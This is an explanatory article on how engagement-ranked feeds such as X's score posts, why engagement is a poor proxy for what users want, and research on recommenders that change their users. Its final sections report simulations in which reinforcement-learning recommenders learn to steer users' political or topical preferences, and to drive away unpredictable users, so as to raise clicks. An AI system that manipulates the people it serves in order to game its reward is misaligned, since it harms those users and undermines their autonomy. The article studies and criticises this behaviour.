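# Engagement-optimising recommender systems and the exploitation of attention and anxiety

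## How does a recommender system decide what to show?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts on Facebook and X, videos on YouTube and TikTok, or songs on Spotify. On social media it is also called a feed algorithm. These systems exist because platforms have far more items than anyone could look through, and they now choose much of what billions of people read, watch and hear.

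Most large recommender systems choose items by engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Feed algorithms largely pick the items they predict will generate engagement, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) write in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. A feed that works this way is called engagement-ranked. The older alternative is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Researchers often compare against it to measure the effects of ranking. Critics worry that engagement ranking selects for sensational and polarising material, and whether it does depends partly on how the software works.

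### The path of one post

X, formerly Twitter, is the best example here because it is the only major social network that has published large parts of its feed software. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through the version that X released in 2025. The post is a reply by a user who pays for a blue checkmark and whom the viewer does not follow.

When the viewer opens the For You feed, the software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. The rest, including the reply, come from strangers through a route that merges about 35 sources. No company can run its best model on every post for every viewer, so finding good posts among everything strangers have written requires a test that takes little compute. X (2026) describes one such test in the notes published with its newer feed code. A neural network turns the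 viewer's past engagement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for each post. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the largest totals, which tend to be those that resemble what the viewer has engaged with before.

Filters then remove ineligible posts. The reply must be less than 48 hours old, and the viewer must not have seen it already. The newer code also removes posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the viewer has muted. Other parts of the company's systems then add information about the remaining posts: whether the author has a checkmark, how similar the post is to the viewer's interests, and, if X has turned this feature on, labels from its language model Grok for content such as spam and gore.

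To rank the reply, a model predicts how likely this viewer is to take each of 15 actions on it, such as liking or answering it. The software combines the 15 predictions into a single ranking score, which determines the order of the feed. If X uses the default values in the code, the software then multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the account, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, leaving 0.5625 of the original score.

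A final set of filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as violent, adult or spam. The software then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements, suggestions of accounts to follow and other modules, and sends the result to the viewer's phone.

The platform then logs how the viewer reacts, or that they scrolled past. The system uses these records to make its next predictions for this viewer, and the model also learns from them about everyone else. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on X's code for the Russian site SecurityLab, reports from the company's own comments that a complaint about a post mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave similarly. The complaint counts towards ranking only if the post reached the complainer through the home feed, so a crowd that opens a post from a link in a group chat and reports it en masse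 should achieve little.

Recommendations shape behaviour, and that behaviour trains the next recommendations, a cycle engineers call a feedback loop. The platform collects data on how people respond to the posts it shows, but gets no direct data on the posts it holds back unless it uses exploration, which means showing some posts whose appeal is uncertain and recording the response.

### The ranking score

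The score itself is a weighted sum. For a given viewer and a given post,

score = Σₐ wₐ × P(a)

where *a* runs over the actions the model predicts, P(a) is the probability that this viewer will take that action on this post, and wₐ is the weight that the platform has attached to the action. A weight can be negative, so that a likely complaint pulls a post down.

A feed might count only two actions, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. Post A is a pleasant photograph. The model gives it a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.005 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.15. Post B is an argument, with a 0.02 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.32. Post B ranks higher, with more than twice Post A's score, even though the viewer is only a fifth as likely to like it.

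The ranking depends on the weights. If a reply counted the same as a like, A would win by 0.105 to 0.05. The order flips once a reply is worth more than 3.2 likes, and the company cannot determine from the data whether a reply should be worth more or less than that. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a paper on X's algorithm, distinguishes predicting the probabilities from setting the weights. The predictions are forecasts, which can be more or less accurate, while the weights are the platform's judgement about what each reaction is worth.

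The probabilities in the formula describe one viewer's likely behaviour, though people often misread the formula as a tally of votes. The same post therefore has a different score for each person who might see it, and a post with no likes can still rank first for someone. The two-action formula also doesn't distinguish an angry reply from a friendly one, which considerably affects what X's feed shows.

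Another limitation of a weighted sum concerns the feed as a whole. In X's newer model, each candidate's score depends on the viewer but not on the other posts in the batch. X chose this deliberately because it makes scores consistent and lets the company store and reuse them. But the tenth post on a theme then gets the same score it would have had as the first, so any variety has to come from a later step. X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one in the feed, using a multiplier that, according to Antipov, decays by half each time, to a floor of 0.25. A separate component then rearranges the feed so that neighbouring posts are less alike.

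### Why engagement became the objective

Early recommender systems relied more on asking people what they liked. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings ten per cent more accurately than its own software did. A rating is a stated preference, which is what a person says they want. A click or an hour of viewing shows a revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. Most people rarely rate anything, but everyone who uses a service produces a great deal of behavioural data without any extra effort.

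Platforms optimise for engagement because it is easy to measure, according to Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of X's feed described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). They use it as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the user's interest in the content. Platforms that live on advertising also have a financial reason, since they can show more advertisements the longer people stay. Almost all of Meta's income comes from advertising. Engagement also suits the way these companies develop software. An engineer who gives a new ranking formula to one per cent of users can see within days whether they click more, but would wait far longer to learn whether they are glad of it.

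The companies have changed which behaviour they count several times. YouTube at first favoured videos that drew many clicks, and uploaders responded with misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 the company switched to watch time, reasoning that people who feel cheated stop watching. Covington, Adams and Sargin, three Google engineers, explained in 2016 how the ranking model did this. It learned from past occasions on which YouTube had shown someone a video, and those that led to a click were weighted by how long the person then watched. The model's output therefore approximated the expected watch time for each video shown, and YouTube ranked videos mainly by that estimate. A video that fewer people open but watch to the end can then rank above one that many people open and abandon. Watch time was a better proxy than clicks, though it was still a measure of behaviour.

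In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family, over passive viewing. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal published the feed's internal point system, based on documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. Further multipliers depended on how close the people interacting were.

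The Washington Post, working from the same documents, reported that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. It lowered the weight of all reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the angry face to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two. For about three years, clicking the angry face to object to a post caused the system to show that post to more people, which Facebook could have prevented by changing one number.

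TikTok relies most openly on viewing time. Its public explanation of June 2020 gave watching a longer video from beginning to end as an example of a strong indicator of interest, and the viewer and creator being in the same country as a weak one. Its help pages add that for most users, interactions, which may include time spent watching, generally weigh more than other information. Neither text gives numbers. In December 2021 The New York Times described an internal TikTok document that sets out the formula in simplified form, and the company confirmed that the document was genuine. The formula is again a weighted sum, in which predicted likes, predicted comments, the chance that the video plays at all, and the expected playing time are each multiplied by a value. Unlike the other signals, viewing time doesn't require the user to decide anything. Liking a video is deliberate, but a user may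 linger over a car crash for eight seconds without choosing to.

### What X has published

X has disclosed details of its recommender more than once, and the disclosures differ most over the weights. Documentation published with the first release, in March 2023, gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A reply was therefore worth 27 likes, though many articles mistakenly say 27 reposts. Bekavac and Mayer found no such figures in the 2025 release. Its 30 ranking weights all default to zero and the real values are set elsewhere, so readers could see which reactions X predicted but not how it weighted them.

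In January 2026 X published a rewritten system. Its ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the company's own Grok. The 2023 model used several thousand features of users, authors and posts. X states that the new one has no hand-designed features. It relies almost entirely on revealed preference, inferring what is relevant from the sequence of things the user has liked, replied to and shared. In the May 2026 version of the code, the model predicts fifteen actions. Eleven normally count in a post's favour: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, clicking on the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a photograph, sharing, dwelling on the post and following the author. The other four are pressing "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting.

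The dwelling prediction is a change from the first code release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the formula released then apparently did not use a prediction of whether a user would pause over a post. It counted this in Twitter's favour, because a system that optimises for pauses will spread material that people cannot help staring at.

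X left the weights out in January, along with the training data and the trained model. It gave "security reasons" for withholding the weights, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), where John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the release redacted and said it could not support a real audit. Seven months later the company reversed itself. On 13 August 2026 it published its working weights, together with filters and the code that trains the model. Antipov lists them:

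| Predicted action | Weight | Relative to a like |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing by copying the link | 20 | 40 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 | 2 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Clicking on an outside link | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Opening a photograph or video | 0.05 | 0.1 |
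| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −468 |

A reply now counts ten times as much as a like, the same ratio as in the example above, so the argument still scores about twice as high as the photograph. Under the 2023 weights, it would have scored three and a half times as high.

When the negative weights were published, some users concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes. X added a clarification the next day. The weights multiply probabilities, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so for a typical post the expected loss from reports is less than half the expected gain from likes. The negative weights can still change how particular posts rank. In the example with X's August weights, the photograph scores 0.075 and the argument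 0.16. The two would change places if the model predicted that the viewer was just 0.2 percentage points more likely to press "not interested" on the argument than on the photograph. Pressing that button is the closest thing in the formula to stating a preference. Even a rare stated preference can outweigh a good deal of revealed preference, provided that people press the button and the model learns to predict when they will.

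The weights keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary from early December 2026, Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72, after three intermediate values since August. A reply between two people who follow each other has a weight of 20. Staying on a post for at least ten seconds after clicking into it adds 0.385, and a bookmark adds nothing.

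Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X is withholding the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules, so as not to help people evade them. Even the published part can be hard to interpret. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, and X says such a post earns no points for the replies it is likely to get. That would be a substantial change to what the feed rewards, but Mick could not find the final switch for it in the public code and can only guess that it is on.

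## Why is engagement a poor measure of what people want?

Ranking by engagement treats what people do as evidence of what they want. This is often reasonable, since someone who buys the same bread every week probably likes it. The inference is weaker for a feed, where each decision takes a second or less and the next video has often already started. People keep scrolling past the point where they would have liked to stop, and the platform logs those minutes the same way as minutes they were glad to spend.

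A feed can get more engagement than another while being worse for its users. Suppose that after each item a user continues with probability p, so that a session averages 1/(1 − p) items. If one feed gives the user 2 units of value per item and p is 0.6, its sessions average 2.5 items and are worth 5 units. Another feed is slightly worse than what the user would otherwise have done with the time, at −0.2 units per item, but p is 0.9, so its sessions average 10 items and are worth −2 units. A company that compares them by items viewed will rate the harmful feed four times as highly.

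### Two selves

People may keep watching a harmful feed even when they would rather have it taken away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party where a guest eats nearly all of a bowl of potato chips and the host, seeing this, refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away, but would have welcomed a refill of salad. Like the well-meaning host, the platform in their model aims only to make its users happy, and it goes wrong because it infers their wishes from their behaviour. The problem would therefore remain even if no advertising money were at stake.

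The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a deliberating self. Items arrive one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Only when an item fails to appeal does the deliberating self get to decide whether to stay. Four quantities govern what happens:

- p, the feed's "moreishness", is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
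- q, its span, is the chance after each item that the deliberating self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the deliberating self while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead, per item.

A session has two phases. While the deliberating self is still interested, it gains v − W per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self may carry on for a further p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs the user W in lost time. Adding the phases gives

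session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A rise in p therefore lengthens the session and lowers its value. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the formulas give these results for three feeds:

| Feed | Items the user wanted | Items beyond that | Session length | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest longer (q = 0.87, p = 0) | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
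| More moreish (q = 0.8, p = 0.71) | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Each change makes sessions 50% longer. One makes the user better off and the other removes all the benefit the user got from the feed, but a company that looks only at session length cannot tell which change it has made.

If p, the moreishness of the content, rises any further, the user leaves. The deliberating self decides whether to open the app, and in the model it knows the average value of a visit, including the part it will not control. As p rises, engagement therefore climbs steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement peaks exactly where the value to the user reaches zero. They also point out that the people who publicly announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

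A user who could estimate the value of a visit this well would never choose to open the feed worth −2. People would see it only if they misjudged its value or never decided to visit, as when a friend embeds a video in a message. It is generous to assume that people can estimate what a visit will do for them, and engagement is a worse guide to what they want if they can't.

Moreishness isn't always bad, though, because things that grip the impulsive self are often more enjoyable for the deliberating self too. Suppose that in the example v rises by 0.8 as p goes from 0 to 1. Value then rises at first, from 2.5 to a peak of 3.5 when sessions average 6 items. A platform that maximises engagement will go past that point to almost 11 items, where the value is again zero. Engagement can also mislead without an impulsive self, if items hold people longer because each delivers less. For example, a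 long series of instructional videos takes up more of people's time when one short video would have been enough.

### Temptation and the alternatives

Kleinberg and colleagues are concerned with how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look instead at which item a person picks. Each item has some enrichment, which is what the person gets out of it, and some temptation, which is its pull at the moment of choosing. The person picks the option with the highest value of

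λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the person gives to enrichment. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, because people reflect more when they rate a film than when they choose one. One of the three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, from Netflix's postal service and returned the disc four months later, unwatched. The author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight.

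The flight matters because it took away the alternatives. A recommender competes with everything else the user could be doing, so the items it recommends may not be the ones the user consumes. The following invented scores, built on the paper's own examples, show what can happen:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Pull when choosing (λ = 0.25) | Rating afterwards (λ = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
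| Lecture on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Online gambling, off the platform | 0 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

A recommender that relies on ratings offers the lecture, but the user gambles instead and gets nothing of value. One that relies on clicks offers the cat video, which the user watches, for an enrichment of 2. The best choice is the science show, because it is just tempting enough to beat gambling and gives an enrichment of 6. If the platform also shows the cat video, the user picks that instead and the enrichment falls to 2. The extra recommendation leaves the user much worse off, whereas in standard theory it could do no harm because people can ignore it.

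The opposite advice applies to a student who should be revising for an exam. Almost anything on the platform is worth less than revision, so the best recommendation is something dull enough that the student goes back to work, or nothing at all.

Anwar and colleagues tested a recommender built on these principles with 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It produced more enrichment than four rivals, including one that ranked by clicks and one that ranked by ratings. They repeated the test with real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but had to simulate which films people were offered and which they chose. The simulated users behaved according to the theory, so the tests show that the method works if the theory is right. Anwar and colleagues also think the theory suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, where a person has consumed a post almost as soon as it appears.

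### Goodhart's law and the proxy theorem

Goodhart's law, based on a 1975 observation by the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, and all four can affect feeds. Uploaders game the measure, as they did with misleading titles when YouTube ranked by clicks. Selecting the posts with the highest engagement also favours posts whose engagement overstates their worth. The link between engagement and enjoyment can fail at the extremes. Half an hour of viewing may be a better sign than ten minutes that someone enjoys a service, but five hours may be a sign of something else. Finally, raising engagement may not bring about what it is supposed to measure. Provoking people into commenting on a post doesn't make them care about it, even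 though people do comment on things they care about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of the law for objectives that leave something out. Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Overall welfare is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement quality.

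Suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total welfare of 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement quality, the two quantities it is rewarded for, welfare at first improves, reaching 20 when all four quantities are at 5. Welfare then falls back to 16 when the rewarded quantities reach 7 and the other two drop to 1, and to 14.1 when the other two reach zero. That last step raises the measured score by only about 0.1 but lowers welfare by almost 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of the four quantities as the proxy, and each time welfare eventually fell below its starting level.

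Their theorem covers any proxy that omits at least one thing people value. Under its conditions, continued optimisation eventually pushes welfare below any given level. The theorem assumes that more of every quantity is better, but that the quantities compete for limited resources, so none can grow indefinitely unless another shrinks. Trading one quantity for another must stop being worthwhile at some point, usually because each quantity matters less as it increases. At least one omitted quantity must be able to fall very far, and the proxy must stay fixed while the system pursues it to the limit.

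Real feeds depart from these conditions, partly because companies keep changing the proxy, as Facebook did when it cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such revisions can improve welfare if the operator keeps rewarding whatever currently matters most at the margin and the system moves slowly enough between revisions. But the operator then has to know how much well-being matters at each moment, and well-being was left out of the proxy because it is hard to measure.

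No ranking system reaches the limit either, since it can only select from posts that someone has written. Welfare rises before it falls in the example, so a moderately optimised feed could be better than a chronological one. The theorem doesn't show where on the curve a given platform is. A gain in the proxy also need not reduce welfare if the present feed wastes attention that a better one would use. Stray and colleagues, for instance, report alternative rankings that reduced polarisation without reducing engagement.

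The condition that an omitted quantity can fall very far is also doubtful for users, because they can close the app, and engagement falls when enough of them do. People outside the app, such as the target of a rumour that spreads on it, don't have that protection.

### Evidence from headlines and toxic posts

The theory requires some material to hold attention for reasons other than its value. The largest set of experiments on this comes from Upworthy, a website that became very popular in the early 2010s with emotional headlines. Its editors often drafted 25 headlines for one story, then showed the most promising ones to random groups of visitors and counted clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials from 2013 to 2015, covering about 54,000 headlines shown 205 million times. Because each trial compared headlines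 for the same story, the differences in clicks reflect the wording rather than the news.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent and each positive word lowered it by about 1 per cent. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word would raise it to roughly 1.42 per cent. The effect is small, but it appeared among readers of a site that advertised itself as a source of positive news. A system that ranks by predicted clicks would favour the negative wording without anyone intending it.

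The results varied by emotion. Sad words raised clicks and joyful ones lowered them, as the researchers had predicted. They had also expected words of anger and fear to attract clicks, but anger had no clear effect and fear reduced clicks slightly. Earlier research had linked both emotions to sharing, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a click is private while sharing is public. The findings weaken the simple claim that platforms profit from frightening people, at least for clicks. They are less reassuring about a feed such as X's, whose published weights value a share or a reply far more than a click. The trials also don't show how readers felt afterwards, so they can't establish that the negative headlines served them badly.

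Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, came closer to testing the feed itself. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. For two weeks it only recorded what they saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments from about half the participants, chosen at random, without telling them. An algorithm estimated what share of human judges would find each text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and the extension hid anything that scored above 0.3. (Jiménez-Durán, in a summary for ProMarket, gives the threshold as 0.2.) This removed 7 per cent of posts, comments and replies and cut the average toxicity score by 73 per cent.

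People then used the platforms less. A combined index of engagement fell by only 0.054 standard deviations, but some of its components changed considerably. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 per cent. Participants saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements there and 6 per cent fewer on Twitter. The toxicity of their own posts fell by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, so a company that cleans up its feed may lose users' time to competitors.

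Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues offer fairly convincing evidence that toxicity itself attracts attention. Any interference with a feed tuned for engagement might reduce engagement, but they point to an earlier Facebook experiment that cut the amount of like-minded content people saw without changing the time they spent. The mix of topics in their own study also hardly changed. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 other people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. The sample in the extension study is narrower than one would like, since it consists of heavy desktop users and the extension did not work on their phones.

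It is less certain whether the attention makes people worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also asked survey participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. Participants seemed to want more after a hateful post than after a comparable neutral one, though the evidence is only suggestive. The amount did not change for a post with swearing, which people found more entertaining than its polite counterpart. The researchers concluded in their 2025 abstract that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned. Their May 2026 revision drops that line from the abstract but keeps the finding that toxic posts arouse curiosity.

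A much larger experiment points in the same direction but is harder to interpret. Kalra (2024) studied 5 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok and replaced the personalised feed with randomly selected posts for a random subset of them. Their exposure to toxic posts about minorities fell by 27 per cent and their use of the platform by 35 per cent. Random selection also stops matching harmless posts to users' tastes, so most of the lost use may have nothing to do with toxicity. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a later version of the study, attributes more of the fall in toxic sharing to people viewing fewer posts than to a weaker tendency to share the toxic ones.

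### The case for engagement

Engagement is still some evidence of what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if nothing on a platform is very moreish and everything on it is roughly equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result available. A service for recipes or chess lessons might come close to meeting those conditions.

People also return to what they value. The decision to open an app in the morning is usually calmer than the decision to watch one more video at midnight, and in the two-selves model the deliberating self makes the morning decision. Counting how many people come back, and how often, therefore gives a platform information that session length does not. A change that makes sessions longer but drives some users away probably made the feed more moreish. According to Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University,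 TikTok's recommender already optimises for continued use as well as time spent.

But returning to a platform is good evidence that people value it only if they are free to leave. Cooper and Arnao argue that people on the largest networks are not, because their friends are there and they fear missing out. They say engagement ranking survives because competition is weak. TikTok's rise complicates this argument, since a strong new competitor led YouTube and Instagram to imitate its feed and pursue engagement more effectively. Cooper and Arnao reply that the challengers also depend on advertising and so have the same incentives. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, even a company without those incentives would misjudge what people want as long as it inferred this from their behaviour.

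The obvious alternative, asking people what they want, has problems too. Few users answer surveys, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Answers can reflect the person someone would like to be. For example, someone may say they love long historical films but never watch their copy of *Lawrence of Arabia*. Ratings may also partly reflect temptation, a possibility that Anwar and colleagues include in their model. In their simulations, ranking by clicks left users better off than ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching than what it offered, because ranking by clicks kept users away from those alternatives.

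A deeper objection is that both models are built on an assumption about whose judgement counts. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences people form when they deliberate as their real ones. But someone who spends an evening on comedy clips and calls it a waste may be reporting a real loss, or may be applying a standard of productive leisure that they have never lived by and would not enjoy. Neither behaviour alone nor a survey can settle which. The objection is weakest when people try to restrain themselves in advance, for example by setting a time limit, because they are then acting on their regret.

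Surveys may be more useful for checking engagement as a measure than for replacing it, since a modest sample can show whether people are more or less satisfied after long sessions. In the two-selves model, if satisfaction keeps rising with session length, the company can safely optimise for time. If it rises and then falls, the content is good but too hard to stop consuming.

Another way to check whether people want to keep watching is to make a small design change, such as suggesting a break. The suggestion hardly affects people who still want to watch, but it gives those who were only carrying on a chance to leave. If many users stop at the break, much of the viewing time the platform had counted as a success was unwanted.

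## Can a recommender learn to change its users instead of serving them?

The models in the previous section describe how badly engagement measures what people want, assuming that what they want is fixed. But tastes change, and a feed can be one of the causes. Someone with no interest in poker in January may be watching an hour of it every night by June, after a recommender has shown them a few hundred clips. A preference shift is a change like this, in which recommendations alter what the user wants.

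Those six months could have several explanations. The feed may have narrowed by accident, as the user clicked on one clip, the system showed more, and the interest grew with exposure. Or the user may have had a weakness for poker all along, which the system found and fed. A third possibility is steering, where the system shows poker to someone who isn't yet interested in it, because people who acquire the taste click more afterwards. The platform's records could look much the same in all these cases, but the remedies differ. More variety helps against narrowing but does little for someone with a gambling problem. Steering depends on how the company trains the system, particularly on whether training credits a recommendation for what the user does later.

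### Narrowing by accident

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models narrowing as a cycle between one user and one recommender. The user has an interest score for each item, and a higher score makes a click more likely. When the user sees an item, its score typically rises a little if they click on it and falls by the same amount if they don't. The researchers call an interest degenerate if it can move any distance from where it started. They prove that, under mild conditions, interest in any item the system keeps showing becomes degenerate. Roughly, the conditions are that interest above some level has a chance of rising further and interest below it has a chance of falling.

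They then simulated a user who sees five items at a time for 5,000 rounds, and compared five ways of choosing the items. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly, and always showed the top five items, narrowed those interests faster than two recommenders that had to learn them through exploration. Random selection was slowest, but the user's interests still drifted. In this model, better predictions make the narrowing faster.

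Users' tastes narrowed fastest when the recommender chose items by how strongly a click would reinforce the user's interest. That rule also produces the most clicks in the long run. A system that has learned to maximise long-run clicks could therefore choose the same items as one designed to narrow its users' tastes.

Exploration usually slows the process, but it can speed it up by finding the items that most strongly reinforce a user's interest. Steadily adding new items slows it more reliably, because the system then never has to show any one item indefinitely. This assumes that clicking on something makes people want more of it. People also get bored, and if the tenth poker clip lowered the user's interest, the same recommender would move on to something else. Jiang and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on how people's interests change, which their simulation doesn't test.

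### When steering pays

Suppose a platform makes 100 recommendations to one user. If it serves the user's current tastes, the user clicks on half of them. It could instead start with 20 items that the user likes less and clicks on only 30 per cent of the time. Those items change the user's tastes, and the user then clicks on 70 per cent of the remaining 80.

| | First 20 items | Next 80 items | Total clicks |
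|---|---|---|---|
| Serve current tastes | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | 80 × 0.5 = 40 | 50 |
| Steer | 20 × 0.3 = 6 | 80 × 0.7 = 56 | 62 |

Steering loses 4 clicks over the first 20 items and gains 0.2 of a click on each later item, so it breaks even after 40 recommendations. A system trained to count only the next click never steers, because each of the first 20 items is expected to get fewer clicks than the alternative. Training that counts clicks on all 100 items favours steering, which gets 12 more clicks overall. The usual method for this kind of training is reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which series of actions earns the most total reward.

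Reinforcement learning normally gives later rewards less weight. In the example, steering users still gives the higher total reward if each click counts for 3 per cent less than the one before, but not if it counts for 4 per cent less. The risk that a user will leave has the same effect. If users have a 4 per cent chance of closing the app for good after each item, the platform does better by giving them what they already like.

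The click rates don't show whether the user is worse off. A music service that gradually introduces a listener to jazz could have the same click rates as a feed that turns a casual reader into a conspiracy theorist.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known claim that real feeds steer people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that algorithms that maximise clicks change what people like instead of simply catering to it. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post that questions the claim, quotes him: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The system can then offer these users items they are likely to click on, and Russell suggests that people with extreme political views are more predictable than others. Computing's *Social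 media* reports that he went further in his BBC Reith Lectures, where he claimed that these algorithms are already better than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

Predictability can't be the whole explanation, since a user who predictably ignores everything gives a platform no clicks. Russell's argument holds only if a feed can change users in ways that raise clicks and the training method gives the system credit for doing so. Researchers have mostly studied the training method, using simulated users whose responses they had to assume.

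### Simulated recommenders that steer

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines whether short-sighted training is enough to prevent steering. Its first experiment is a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program whose training counts only the current round should always defect, and ordinary programs did.

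The researchers then trained many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large groups the programs often learned to cooperate, although each copy's training still counted only the current round. Copies that happened to cooperate earned points from their earlier cooperation, so they scored well and the selection step kept them. One short-sighted method failed even without selection. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, because it tended to repeat its actions, which made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

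A repeat of the comparison used a simulated news service, in which every article shown at the top increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much they liked what they were shown. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster, typically until only one type was left. A recommender can become more accurate by driving away readers whose behaviour is hard to predict, which changes who its users are. The simulation had these changes built in, so it shows only that selection can increase them.

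Platforms do something similar when they test new versions of a feed. Suppose a company gives several short-sighted rankers to different groups of users for a month and keeps whichever gets the most engagement. This selects for anything that raises engagement, including changes in the users themselves. That is an inference from a toy experiment, and nobody has demonstrated it on a real platform, but it weakens the argument that short-sighted rankers can't steer users. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the programs, so that none benefited from its own earlier choices. The rotation worked in the game but not in the news service.

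Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define steering precisely and call it user tampering. A recommender tampers with its users if its choices differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. This excludes accidental narrowing, where the system would make the same choices whether or not they changed anyone.

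They trained a reinforcement learner to recommend 30 political articles in a row from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One simulated user, the "strong left" one, clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Each article from the opposing side made a user likelier to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The learner developed a routine for this user:

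- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried out left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leaning.
- In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them.
- In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't influence centrists this way, and served their existing tastes instead. The same pattern appeared with users who had not been part of the training.

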